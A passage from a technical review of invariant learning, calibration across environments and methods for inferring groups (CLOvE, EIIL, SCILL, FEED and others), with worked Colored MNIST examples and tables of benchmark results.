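The printed CLOvE formula can miss miscalibration because it uses the model's confidence (the larger of f(X) and 1 − f(X)) and whether the prediction was correct, instead of the score and the label. Scores of 0.1 and 0.9 therefore both count as 90% confidence. Suppose that in each of two hospitals, half the patients score 0.1 and half score 0.9. In the first hospital, 5% of the patients who score 0.1 are ill, as are 85% of those who score 0.9. In the second, the rates are 15% and 95%. Predictions are right 90% of the time in both hospitals, so CLOvE is zero, although the pairwise gap is 0.10. Wald and colleagues state that CLOvE is zero only for a perfectly calibrated classifier,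 but under their definition of calibration, the formula would have to use the score and the label for this to be true. The difference does not matter on Colored MNIST, where the errors for red and green images mirror each other.

### Recalibrating a finished model

Wald and colleagues also tried correcting the scores after training with isotonic regression, a standard method that replaces each score without reversing the order of any two cases. Their "naive" version fits the correction to validation data pooled from all environments. Their "robust" version chooses the correction that minimizes the largest mean squared error in any single environment.

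The robust criterion can make the worst calibration error larger. Among the patients with a score of 0.9, 85% are ill in the first hospital and 95% in the second. Naive recalibration keeps the score at 0.90, which is wrong by 0.05 in each hospital. Mean squared error also includes the unpredictable part of the outcome, which is 0.1275 in the first hospital and 0.0475 in the second. The first hospital therefore has the higher error at any score above 0.5, so the robust method sets the score to 0.85, which is best for that hospital but wrong by 0.10 in the second.

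Neither correction changes which features the model uses. For a yes-or-no label, they can change a decision only by moving a case's score across the threshold, and they can reduce the sufficiency gap only by giving the same score to cases that previously had different scores. When recalibration alone raises accuracy in a new hospital, the old threshold was probably in the wrong place.

### Penalizing the sufficiency gap directly

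Penalizing calibration error imposes a stricter condition than sufficiency. Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi (2025), in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*, instead penalize the conditional mutual information between label and group given the score. They prove that, for a binary label, the pooled gap is at most 0.71 times the square root of this mutual information, measured in nats. For the color classifier on Colored MNIST, the bound is 0.07 and the actual gap is 0.05.

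During training, they estimate the sufficiency gap by comparing the losses of two small models that predict the label from the main model's output, one with the group and one without. They then train the main model to reduce the difference. Each small model is a single linear layer. If the group enters that layer only as an extra input, the layer can raise or lower one group's calibration curve but can't make it steeper. The estimate would then show no gap for the color classifier, whose curve is steeper in one environment without being higher overall.

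They also tried penalizing the gap directly, using outcome rates estimated by similar small models, and note that this can be noisier. Across eight datasets of tables, images and text, their method reduced the gap by up to 7.2% without a significant loss of accuracy. They were studying labels that were wrong more often for some demographic groups than for others, so these results do not show whether the penalty makes models rely less on spurious features.

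### Calibration and shifted accuracy on Colored MNIST

Wald and colleagues tested whether calibration in the training environments predicts accuracy in a new one. They trained 100 networks each with ordinary training, IRMv1 and CLOvE, randomly varying settings such as the learning rate. They averaged each network's calibration error on held-out images across the training environments and compared it with accuracy in a test environment where the link between color and label reverses. The correlation across all 300 networks was −0.92, so better-calibrated networks were much more accurate there. The IRMv1 penalty, measured on the same held-out images, had a correlation of −0.59 with test accuracy.

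This is strong evidence, but only for a favorable case. Colored MNIST has one spurious feature, whose link to the label differs between the training environments, and reliance on that feature accounts for most of the difference in test accuracy. Also, the measure was calibration error, which is stricter than the sufficiency gap, so some networks may have had high calibration error only because they were overconfident in both environments.

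Wald and colleagues then used calibration to choose a model. They recalibrated each candidate, discarded those whose validation accuracy was below a chosen minimum, and kept the one with the lowest average calibration error. Choosing by validation accuracy alone gave a network with 85% accuracy in the training environments and 11% at test. Their method gave one with 65% at test when the minimum was below 75%, the accuracy of a model that uses shape alone, but test accuracy fell sharply when the minimum was higher. A developer who doesn't already know how accurate a model using only the core features would be has no obvious way to set the minimum.

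Training with CLOvE did not always work better than training with IRMv1. On the original Colored MNIST, IRMv1 produced more networks close to the shape-only solution, which Wald and colleagues attribute to settings they had not tuned for CLOvE. In a version of Kamath's problem where color is the stable feature and shape the spurious one, most CLOvE networks came close to the best possible loss, while the IRMv1 network with the lowest training objective ended up near the faulty solution. When shape was the stable feature again, CLOvE also struggled, because the networks misread digits about as often as the labels disagreed with shape, which was 5% of the time.

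### Results on real data

The same paper tested CLOvE on WILDS, a collection of datasets that differ between training and test in realistic ways:

- **FMoW:** satellite images with 62 types of building or land use. The model trains on images from 2002 to 2013, and the test uses images from 2016 to 2018. The result is the accuracy in the worst of five world regions.
- **Camelyon17:** images of lymph node tissue, some with tumors. The model trains on four Dutch hospitals, and the test uses a fifth.
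- **CivilComments:** online comments, some of them toxic. The groups are comments that mention particular identities, such as female or Muslim, and the table reports average accuracy across groups. All the groups also appear in training.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Naive recalibration | Robust recalibration | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 32.6% | 33.1% | 37.2% | 44.2% |
| Camelyon17 | 66.7% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 75.8% |
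| CivilComments | 63.7% | 77.0% | 79.0% | 80.4% |

The gains over ordinary training are large, but they overstate the effect of the calibration penalty. In these experiments, Wald and colleagues used CLOvE to train a new network with three hidden layers on the features of a finished network. They used validation data that the original network had never trained on, which added 60,000 images on Camelyon17. Naive recalibration used the same extra data, so it is a fairer baseline, and it accounts for about four-fifths of the gain on CivilComments and half of it on Camelyon17. A better control would train the same new layers on the same data with λ set to zero, but the published tables don't include one.

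Each figure is an average over four runs. On Camelyon17, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 8.9 points after naive recalibration and 4.9 with CLOvE, so a difference of 4.5 points could be due to chance. On FMoW, the runs varied by only about 2 points, so CLOvE's 11-point advantage is clear. For networks originally trained with IRMv1, CLOvE did slightly worse than naive recalibration on CivilComments (68.5% against 69.0%).

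### Invariant learning under fair tuning

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested whether methods like IRMv1 still help when every method gets the same tuning. It compared nine training methods on seven image datasets, with 20 random choices of settings for each method and test environment. Everything was repeated three times, for 45,900 trained networks. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of the three rules used to choose among the networks.

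The results on Colored MNIST depend heavily on the rule. These accuracies are averages over runs that hold out each of the three environments in turn:

| How the network was chosen | Ordinary training | IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out data from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Accuracy when each training environment is left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Accuracy on data from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

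IRMv1 produced better networks, but only someone with labeled data from the test environment could identify them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a training method is incomplete without a rule for choosing among the models it produces. Wald and colleagues proposed such a rule a year later.

On the other six datasets, the environments differ mainly in the images themselves, such as photographs and cartoons of the same objects. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz think the correct label for a given image is probably the same in every environment. If so, ordinary training may leave little sufficiency gap to remove, and their results on these datasets are weak evidence about how well invariant learning handles spurious features.

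IRMv1's poor record also has theoretical explanations. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that a nonlinear classifier can almost fully satisfy the objective while relying heavily on spurious features for most test inputs. The penalty's strength is also hard to set. When Kamath and colleagues changed the agreement rates in three environments by at most half a percentage point, to imitate the noise in a finite sample, a strict version of the constraint accepted only the predictor that gives every image a score of 0.5. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) reported that IRMv1 and its successors still often fail to beat well-tuned ordinary training.

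### Tests since 2024

*Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (Yoshida and Naganuma, 2024) is the closest thing to a replication, and its results are mixed. Yoshida and Naganuma compared ordinary training with IRMv1 and four of its variants. On Colored MNIST, a stronger IRMv1 penalty improved calibration in the test environment. On three datasets where the style or angle of the images changes, they measured how much calibration error varied across environments, including the test environment. The average variance was 13 for ordinary training and 31 for IRMv1, at nearly the same test accuracy. A variant that also compresses the representation had a variance of 9.

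However, two environments can have equal calibration error but different outcome rates. The color classifier on Colored MNIST is overconfident in one training environment and underconfident in the other, with a calibration error of 0.05 in both. The variance of the calibration error across the two environments is therefore zero, while the pairwise gap is 0.10. Yoshida and Naganuma assume in their argument for their measure that models are overconfident in every environment.

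Researchers disagree about which calibration measure to use. Wald and colleagues, like Yoshida and Naganuma, used expected calibration error, which sorts cases into bins. Guy and colleagues call this measure "irreparably problematic".

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, tested a selection rule similar to Wald's. In each of 540 training runs, covering five training methods and three image datasets, they saved 51 copies of the network and chose among them using only data from the training environments. On one dataset, OfficeHome, choosing by calibration error alone picked the untrained network in 94% of runs, with a test accuracy of 2.6%. An untrained network can be well calibrated because its low confidence matches its low accuracy.

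They then considered only copies within half a percentage point of the best validation accuracy and ranked them by a combination of calibration error and logistic loss. On the 360 runs they had not used to develop the rule, the chosen networks gave better probabilities in the test environment than those chosen by accuracy. Test accuracy rose by 0.21 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.50. Across all 540 runs, 14% lost at least one point of test accuracy.

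A tolerance of half a point makes the rule safe but prevents it from rejecting a model that relies on a strong spurious feature. On Colored MNIST, the shape-only model is 10 points less accurate in training than the color model, so the rule would discard the shape-only model before comparing calibration. Copies from a single run may also all rely on the same features. For both reasons, the small gain in accuracy is weak evidence against Wald and colleagues' wider comparison of 300 separately trained networks.

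As of late 2026, the evidence that calibration across environments reveals reliance on a spurious feature is strong for Colored MNIST and suggestive for real data. The gain on FMoW is the most promising real result, but it is unclear how much of it comes from calibration because there was no control for the extra training data. The CivilComments tests used BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards, so they are a weak basis for predictions about today's language models or about reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. A reward model trained on ratings from several groups of people would be a natural case to try, since the groups could serve as environments.

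## Searching for the groups on which the gap is largest

The training methods in the previous section require a record of which environment each case came from, and many datasets have none. Creager and colleagues proposed creating environments by taking a fixed model, the reference classifier, and searching for the division of the data on which its sufficiency gap is largest. If the reference classifier relies on a spurious feature, the search should separate the cases in which that feature predicts the correct label from those in which it predicts the wrong one. A new model would have to ignore the feature to have no gap on this division.

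These methods look for a large gap because invariant learning gains little from environments that hardly differ. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) tested this by training text classifiers on pairs of environments, varying the difference in a spurious feature's strength between the two while keeping the average fixed. In one pair, for example, the strengths were 0.75 and 0.95. Invariant risk minimization reduced to ordinary training when the two strengths were equal. It often started to discard the feature when they differed slightly, and accuracy on shifted data tended to rise as the difference grew.

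### How EIIL divides the data

Creager and colleagues call their method EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning). It has five steps:

1. Train a reference classifier in the ordinary way and freeze it.
2. Give every training case its own number q between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the case belongs to environment 1 and not environment 2. The starting values are random.
3. Calculate the IRMv1 penalty of the reference classifier in both environments, counting each case with weight q in environment 1 and 1 − q in environment 2. Adjust all the q values slightly in the direction that raises the penalty, and repeat.
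4. Assign each case to environment 1 with probability q.
5. Train a new model from scratch on the two environments with an invariant learning method.

The search uses the IRMv1 penalty as a substitute for the gap. This penalty measures whether scaling a model's outputs up or down would lower the loss in an environment. On Colored MNIST, the search adjusts 50,000 numbers, one for each image, over 10,000 steps. The search takes longer than training the small network, but on a larger image task it added only 0.4% to the total training time.

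They also describe a shortcut that needs no gradual search. It sorts the cases into bins by the reference classifier's score, then puts each bin's positives in one environment and its negatives in the other. On Colored MNIST, the reference classifier was so confident that all the images fell into two bins, one with high scores and one with low scores. The shortcut put the high bin's positives with the low bin's negatives, so one environment held all the correct predictions and the other all the errors.

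### From a gap of 0.10 to a gap of 1

The two training environments that come with Colored MNIST give the color classifier a pairwise gap of only 0.10. Suppose an analyst discards them, pools the images, and divides the pool by whether color agrees with the label. The gap follows in three steps:

1. Where color agrees with the label, every red image is positive and every green image is negative. The outcome rates are 1 for red and 0 for green.
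2. Where color disagrees with the label, every red image is negative and every green image is positive. The outcome rates are 0 for red and 1 for green.
3. The color classifier gives all red images one score and all green images another. At both scores the outcome rates differ by 1, so the pairwise gap is 1. No gap can be larger, because outcome rates lie between 0 and 1.

Color agrees with the label for 85% of the pooled images of each color, so the pooled gap is 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255, compared with 0.05 for the original environments.

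The errors in color and shape are independent, so shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both new environments. A classifier that uses only shape still has no gap, so a model trained to remove the gap can keep using shape but must stop using color.

### Why the largest gap is not unique

Many other divisions also give the color classifier the maximum gap of 1. This happens whenever, in each score bin, one environment has only positives and the other has only negatives. Either environment can have the positives in each bin, so ten occupied bins allow 1,024 assignments, or 512 different divisions if the environments' names are ignored.

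One of these divisions puts all positives in environment 1 and all negatives in environment 2. On this label split, any classifier that gives each of its scores to both positive and negative cases has a gap of 1, whatever features it uses. This includes the shape classifier. Training a model to have no gap on the label split is pointless, since only perfect prediction would achieve it.

The pooled form has the same weakness. Its maximum at a score with outcome rate r is 2r(1 − r), which any of these divisions achieves. This is 0.255 for the color classifier and 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375 for the shape classifier. The classifier that ignores the spurious feature has the larger maximum because its scores are less informative about the label. So when an algorithm chose the groups with access to the labels, a large gap is no evidence that a model relies on a spurious feature. The groups are useful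 for training only if the search happens to pick a good division among the many with a large gap.

The IRMv1 penalty can help with this choice, because it sometimes disagrees with the gap. A calculation for the color classifier shows how. Suppose it is calibrated on the pooled images, with scores of 0.85 for red and 0.15 for green. For logistic loss, the slope that IRMv1 penalizes is the average of

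log-odds of the score × (score − label)

The log-odds are 1.73 for red images and −1.73 for green ones. Among the positives, 85% are red, with an error of 0.85 − 1 = −0.15, and 15% are green, with an error of 0.15 − 1 = −0.85. The slope is

0.85 × 1.73 × (−0.15) + 0.15 × (−1.73) × (−0.85) = −0.22 + 0.22 = 0

The negatives mirror the positives, so their slope is zero too. The label split has the largest possible gap and no penalty at all.

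| Division of the pooled images | Pairwise gap | Pooled gap | Slopes in the two environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original environments | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 and −0.09 |
| Color agrees with the label or not | 1 | 0.255 | −0.26 and 1.47 |
| Label | 1 | 0.255 | 0 and 0 |

This contradicts a proof in Creager and colleagues' appendix, which concludes that the label split maximizes both the penalty and the gap. The proof squares the error in each bin before adding up the bins, but IRMv1 adds first and then squares, so errors in different bins can cancel. This cancellation helps here because it steers the gradual search away from the label split and toward the color split. The errors cancel completely only if the classifier is calibrated. If the scores were 0.95 and 0.05, both slopes on the label split would be 0.29 rather than 0.

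### Results on four datasets

Creager and colleagues compared EIIL with ordinary training and, where possible, with a method that knew the groups:

| Dataset and measure | Ordinary training | EIIL | Known groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, test accuracy | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
| Waterbirds, accuracy in the worst group | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% |
| CivilComments, accuracy in the worst group | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% |
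| Adult-Confounded, test accuracy | 31.1% | 78.8% | – |

On Colored MNIST, EIIL did slightly better than invariant risk minimization with the original environments, as the larger gap would suggest. The shortcut of splitting by errors reached 69.0%, so the gradual search was unnecessary there.

Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In training, most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. EIIL put most of the birds with unusual backgrounds in the same environment. The final model was then trained with group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO), which concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss. Average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 96.9%.

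The reference classifier for Waterbirds was trained for only one pass through the data, and longer training gave worse results. Creager and colleagues suspect that networks learn easy features such as background color early. An ordinary network trained to the end also classified every training image correctly, which left no errors to use for splitting the images into groups.

On CivilComments, the dataset of toxic comments from the previous section, the gain from 61.6% to 67.0% came from running GroupDRO on groups split by label, and had little to do with finding a spurious feature. Creager and colleagues tuned the settings of the reference classifier using worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which selected a classifier that gave the same answer for every comment. Its errors were all the comments with the other label, so the two environments were the toxic and the nontoxic comments.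 Running GroupDRO on this split stops the model from neglecting one of the labels.

Adult-Confounded is an altered version of the Adult income data. In its training set, 94% of men and 6% of women have an income above the threshold, among both Black and non-Black people, and in the test set these shares are reversed. EIIL's test accuracy was 78.8%, compared with 61.3% for adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), an earlier method that gives more weight to cases the model predicts poorly. Creager and colleagues also drew calibration curves on the training data for the four combinations of race and sex. The curves differed noticeably between these subgroups for ARL but were closer together for EIIL, although neither method had used the subgroups. This suggests that removing the gap between inferred environments also reduced the gap between real subgroups. However, they give no figure for the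 subgroup gap and describe the curves as still somewhat noisy.

Much of EIIL's gain on these data comes from reweighting. Each environment counts equally in the training loss, so each case in the smaller one counts for more. In one experiment, reweighting without the invariance penalty gave 69.2% test accuracy, and adding the penalty raised it to 79.8%. Random environments with the penalty gave only 17.6%. The full method was also more accurate on the reversed test set than in training (68.7%), so it may have learned to use sex partly in reverse, which would raise accuracy on that test set. On Colored MNIST, a different method reached 90.0% at test and 15.0% in training by learning to predict the opposite of what color indicates.

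These comparisons also overstate how well the methods would do without any group labels. The Adult-Confounded experiments allowed 20 settings of each method to be tried on the test data, and the CivilComments experiments required a validation set with known groups.

### When the reference classifier uses the core feature

EIIL makes the new model ignore whatever the reference classifier relied on, so it fails if the reference classifier relied on the core feature. Creager and colleagues showed this by varying the label noise in Colored MNIST. At the original noise of 25%, the reference classifier uses color. Below 10%, shape is the better predictor, and ordinary training produces a network that uses shape and does well at test time, while EIIL performs poorly. Between 10% and 20%, EIIL does better than ordinary training but worse than invariant risk minimization with the original environments.

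The same arithmetic explains why EIIL fails at low noise. If the reference classifier uses shape, its errors are the images whose shape disagrees with the label. Separating these errors from the correct predictions gives shape a gap of 1, while color agrees with the label 85% of the time in both environments and has no gap. Invariant learning therefore discards shape and keeps color. When Creager and colleagues replaced the trained reference classifier with one hard-coded to use color, EIIL worked well at every noise level.

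Nothing in the pooled data can reveal which feature the reference classifier ought to use. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove this with two accounts of how the same data could have arisen:

| | Shape agrees with label | Color agrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| Color is spurious | 75% in both environments | 80% in one, 90% in the other |
| Shape is spurious | 80% in one, 70% in the other | 85% in both environments |

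If the environments are equally large, pooling them gives the same dataset under both accounts. Both clues are right for 63.75% of images, only color for 21.25%, only shape for 11.25%, and neither for 3.75%. An algorithm that sees only the images and labels must produce the same model under both accounts, so a model that relies on one clue will be wrong under one of the accounts. Lin and colleagues extend the result to any such pooled dataset in which the spurious features carry information about the label.

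They then built the version in which shape is spurious and tested several methods on both:

| Method | Test accuracy when color is spurious | Test accuracy when shape is spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization with known environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL assumes that ordinary training picks up the spurious feature. That assumption is wrong when shape is spurious, and EIIL then makes a mostly sound model much worse. Only the method that was given the environments did well on both datasets.

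Lin and colleagues propose using partial information about where cases came from, such as the date or location of a satellite image. Their method also searches for the division with the largest penalty, but the division can depend only on this extra information. It therefore cannot sort cases by label unless the date or location itself reveals the label. A developer still has to choose information related to how the spurious feature varies. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) uses the assumption of a stable representation to motivate its search for diverse environments, but its mathematical guarantees don't depend on that assumption. A developer cannot use these guarantees to identify the core features either.

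### Falsity exposure and label balance

Even a reference classifier that uses only spurious features may produce poor groups. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) gives two conditions that inferred groups should meet. The paper assumes that the core and spurious features are independent among cases with the same label.

One condition, which they call falsity exposure, concerns any quantity h that can be computed from the spurious features. If h has the same link to the label in every group, it must have no link to the label at all. By their theorem, if some h violates this condition, the best invariant predictor is the probability of a positive label given the core features and h, because adding h improves the predictions without creating a gap. This predictor fails once the link between h and the label changes. *Is Spurious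 Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* similarly requires the differences between given environments to expose every component of the spurious features.

The other condition, label balance, requires every group to have the same ratio of positives to negatives. Chen and colleagues prove that if groups based on the spurious features and the label violate this condition, no score can be both sufficient across the groups and independent of the spurious features among cases with the same label. This is the conflict between sufficiency and separation again, but with inferred groups instead of demographic ones.

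The split by color on Colored MNIST satisfies both conditions. Splitting by label also satisfies them as written, even though that split is useless. It satisfies label balance because the definition skips groups in which a label is missing, and it satisfies falsity exposure because nothing can have the same link to the label in a group of positives as in a group of negatives. So the conditions are necessary but not sufficient for good groups.

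Splitting by errors can violate falsity exposure when there are two spurious features. Chen and colleagues built PC-MNIST, a dataset in which each digit has a color and a small black patch in one of two corners. In training, color agrees with the label 90% of the time, the patch 70% and shape 75%. A reference classifier that uses color and patch follows color whenever the two disagree, because color agrees with the label more often. Its errors are therefore exactly the images whose color disagrees with the label. The patch agrees with the label 70% of the time among both these errors and the correct predictions, so it has no gap, and invariant learning removes color but keeps the patch.

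If an ideal model combined shape and patch, its decisions would still follow shape, because shape is the stronger cue. Its accuracy would stay at 75% on the test set, where color and patch are unrelated to the label, and only its probabilities would be wrong. It would give a digit from 5 to 9 a score of 0.875 or 0.56 depending on the patch, when the true rate in the test set is 75% in both cases. Real networks misidentify some digits, and the patch can then change their decisions.

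Label balance fails on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. Models trained on it tend to answer yes when the two sentences share many words. When Chen and colleagues applied EIIL's search to MNLI, the ratio of one label to another was 2.87 in one group and 0.17 in the other.

Their own method, SCILL, meets both conditions if the reference classifier is ideal. It sorts the cases by the reference classifier's score and keeps splitting them at the median until the score and the label are no longer clearly related within any group. It then weights the cases so that the labels have the same proportions in every group. On Colored MNIST, this would put the red images in one group and the green images in another, and balance the labels in each. Color would then no longer predict the label.

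SCILL's groups don't have a large gap for the reference classifier. Each score occurs in only one group, so the pooled gap is zero and the pairwise gap is undefined. SCILL still did better than EIIL in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The table gives test accuracy with the IRMv1 penalty. The HANS test set contains sentence pairs in which counting shared words doesn't predict the label.

| Method | PC-MNIST, settings chosen on training-like data | PC-MNIST, settings chosen on test-like data | HANS, settings chosen on training-like data | HANS, settings chosen on test-like data |
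|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50.6% | 54.5% | 64.9% | 64.9% |
| EIIL | 50.6% | 63.6% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| SCILL | 62.5% | 67.5% | 69.1% | 68.7% |

An experiment on PC-MNIST tested the two conditions separately, using groups built from the true spurious features instead of a trained reference classifier. With settings chosen on test-like data, accuracy was 70.2% with SCILL's groups and 63.9% with the split into correct predictions and errors, although both had balanced labels. Deliberately miscalculating SCILL's weights, so that the labels were no longer balanced, lowered its accuracy to 59.4%. On MNLI, adding balanced weights to EIIL's groups did not help.

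These results are good evidence that both conditions matter on PC-MNIST, which Chen and colleagues designed to violate falsity exposure. The advantage on HANS is less impressive, because two older methods that adjust the training loss directly, without forming groups, scored 69.2% and 69.1% with the same reference classifier.

### Making the reference classifier rely on easy features

A method called FEED (frustratingly easy environment discovery) keeps the idea of a split by color but trains the reference classifier to be as biased as possible. It starts with two random halves of the data and trains the reference classifier on one of them. The loss is generalized cross-entropy,

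(1 − pᵏ) / k

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label and k is a setting. Compared with ordinary logistic loss, each case's influence on training is multiplied by pᵏ, so the cases that the model already finds easy count for more. After each pass, FEED moves the cases that the model handles well into the half it trains on and the rest into the other half. The model therefore never has to learn the cases that contradict its shortcut.

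This makes FEED less dependent on which feature predicts best. In a version of Colored MNIST with 10% label noise, where an ordinarily trained model learned shape and EIIL could not find useful environments, FEED still divided the images exactly by whether color agreed with the label. Of the 56 waterbirds on land in Waterbirds, it grouped 50 with the other exceptions, and most of the remaining six had backgrounds that look like water. But FEED assumes that the spurious feature is easier to learn than the core feature. If color were the core feature, as in Lin and colleagues' second dataset, FEED would presumably divide the images by color and train the final model to ignore it.

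The FEED paper also grades environments by the pairwise gap of a hypothetical classifier that uses only the spurious feature. On Colored MNIST, this gap is 1 for FEED's environments and about 0.85 for EIIL's, calculated from the shares the paper reports. In a harder dataset built for the paper, the spurious feature is the position of a small square in a gray image. The gap there was about 0.97 for FEED and 0.75 for EIIL, and the environments with the larger gap also gave more accurate final models.

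However, this grading would get one case from the same experiments wrong. When FEED used ordinary logistic loss on the images with squares, it divided them by label, and invariant learning on the resulting environments failed. A complete label split has a gap of 1, higher than the 0.97 of FEED's successful split. A developer who grades inferred groups by the gap should therefore also check that each group contains both labels in similar proportions. The grade also requires knowing the spurious feature, so it works for benchmarks but not for a dataset whose spurious features are unknown.

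### Methods since 2023

Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, avoid the label split by using two datasets as fixed groups and searching for the feature. Their method, GIC, needs a second dataset in which the spurious feature is somewhat more or less common than in the training data. It trains a classifier whose output predicts the training labels well but has a different link to the label in the second dataset. GIC measures this difference with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which takes the place of the sufficiency gap between the two datasets. An output that copied the label would score zero, because its link to the label would be the same in both. GIC then forms a group from each combination of label and output. Han and Zou report that models trained on these groups perform nearly as well as models trained on the true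 groups. The method's weakness is that it will pick up any feature whose link to the label differs between the two datasets, even a core feature.

*Discovering environments with XRM* (2023) chooses the reference classifier without group labels. It trains two classifiers on random halves of the data, and each learns to imitate the other's confident mistakes on cases the other was not trained on. This pushes both toward spurious features. The method selects its settings by the number of imitated mistakes, then builds the final environments from the mistakes each classifier makes on the other's half of the data.

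*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) removes the need to stop the reference classifier early. A fully trained network classifies typical cases by a shared rule but fits the exceptions one by one, so a fixed perturbation of the input changes its predictions for the exceptions far more often. Rebalancing the training data according to these changes raised accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known.

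Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, object to using a fixed reference classifier because the division reflects what that classifier has learned, not what the new model is learning. Creager and colleagues had tried updating the model and the environments together and found no benefit. ProME divides the data using an earlier stage of the model it goes on to train. It measures how much closer the model's representation of each case is to the average for that case's class than to the average for the other class, then splits the cases at the median.

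A median split can't reach a gap of 1 on Colored MNIST, because color disagrees with the label in only 15% of the images. Even if all of these fell in the lower half, the rest of that half, 35% of all images, would have colors that agree with the label. Color would then agree with the label for 70% of the lower half and 100% of the upper half, which gives the color classifier a pairwise gap of 0.30. This is still three times the gap of the original environments, and because the halves are equal in size, both contain plenty of images.

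On three benchmarks of photographs and comments, including Waterbirds, ProME's accuracy in the worst group averaged 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. ProME forms its environments without group labels, but it still makes considerable use of them, because it needs a validation set with known groups to fit the final layer and to choose among the saved versions of the model.

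## When a model relies on a spurious feature and shows no gap

Developers usually test a model on the hospitals or other sources already in the data, rather than searching for groups with a large gap as in the previous section. A zero gap across these sources means only that the outcome rate at any given score is the same in every source where that score occurs. A model can meet this condition while relying entirely on a spurious feature.

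### Environments with the same spurious link

Suppose color agrees with the label for 85% of the images in both training environments of Colored MNIST. A classifier that uses only color gives red images a score of 0.85 and green images a score of 0.15, which match the actual outcome rates in both environments. The gap is therefore zero, but accuracy drops to 10% in the test environment. More images from the same two environments would not reveal the reliance on color, because the outcome rates for each color are the same in both.

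A small difference between environments is nearly as unhelpful as none. In the linear model analyzed in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, the number of cases needed to find the stable features is proportional to 1/γ², where γ measures how much the spurious features vary between environments, so halving γ quadruples the data required. In the paper's simulations, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of stable features identified from 20% to 100%.

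Its experiment on Colored MNIST is less convincing. When the difference in color's reliability between environments rose from 0 to 0.8, worst-group accuracy rose from 61% to 84% with invariant risk minimization, but it also rose from 54% to 76% with ordinary training, which ignores the environments. Two reliabilities that differ by 0.8 must average between 0.4 and 0.6, so if the environments were equally large, color was almost useless for predicting the label in the pooled data, and learning it would not have helped any method much.

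The text experiments in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* avoid this problem by keeping the average strength of the spurious feature fixed while varying the difference in its strength between training environments. In one task, a model predicts whether readers found a book review helpful, and the spurious feature is a word such as "moon" or "sun" inserted throughout the text. In the main experiment, the word agreed with the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. On a test set with this link reversed, invariant risk minimization had an accuracy of 67.2%, compared with 11.7% for ordinary training. The advantage disappears when the word agrees with the label equally often in both environments.

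A developer can check for variation by calculating the correlation between each feature and the label in every environment, then taking the range across environments. If no range is large, a small gap is little evidence about whether the model relies on spurious features. The June 2026 paper on learnability summarizes the ranges by taking their median across a network's learned features. On Colored MNIST, the median was 0.45 for very different environments and 0.12 for environments with no difference in color. The second figure is probably above zero because of noise, since a range, like an absolute gap, can't be negative.

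The median can also miss a single feature that behaves differently from the rest. And variation in one spurious feature does not expose another. Two hospitals may use different metal tokens but have the same habit of X-raying their sickest patients at the bedside. A model that ignores the tokens and relies on the portable-machine marker would pass. (Falsity exposure is the condition that rules this out for inferred groups.)

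### Differences that cancel

Even when every spurious feature varies, the differences can offset each other within a score, as in the earlier example with environments A and B. The model in that example also used a stable feature, but a model can show no gap without one. Suppose two kinds of token are equally common in each hospital. In the first hospital, 90% of patients with one kind are ill, as are 70% of patients with the other. In the second hospital, the rates are swapped. A model that gives every patient with either token a score of 0.8 has no gap at that score, because 80% of these patients are ill in both hospitals.

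*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* proves a general version of this for linear models with normally distributed features. If there are at least as many spurious features as training environments, some predictor uses only spurious features, passes the invariance test and has a lower training loss than the best predictor based on the stable features. Choosing the model with the lowest training loss among those that pass would therefore favor the spurious predictor over the stable one.

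Comparing illness rates separately for each token would reveal the problem, but someone would have to suspect the tokens first. Testing the model on a third hospital, where the illness rate is 50% for both tokens, would also reveal it. This requires only data from another hospital, but that hospital has to differ in a way that breaks the cancellation.

### Inputs that reveal the environment

A more flexible model can remove the gap by using information about which environment each case comes from. For example, a color classifier that receives the environment as an input can have no gap on Colored MNIST. It scores red images 0.9 and green images 0.1 in one environment, and 0.8 and 0.2 in the other, but its predicted label still depends only on color. A model that doesn't receive the environment as an input can do the same if the images contain a mark that identifies the environment.

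This works for any representation Φ(X), as Liu and colleagues proved, if the score is E[Y | Φ(X), A], the outcome rate among cases with the same features in the same group. The proof is short:

1. Take the cases in group a with score s. Their features may differ, but for each value of the features, the share of positives in group a is s, because that is how the score was defined.
2. An average of shares that all equal s is also s. The outcome rate among all cases in group a with score s is therefore s.
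3. The same is true in every other group, so the rate for everyone together is s too, and the gap is zero.

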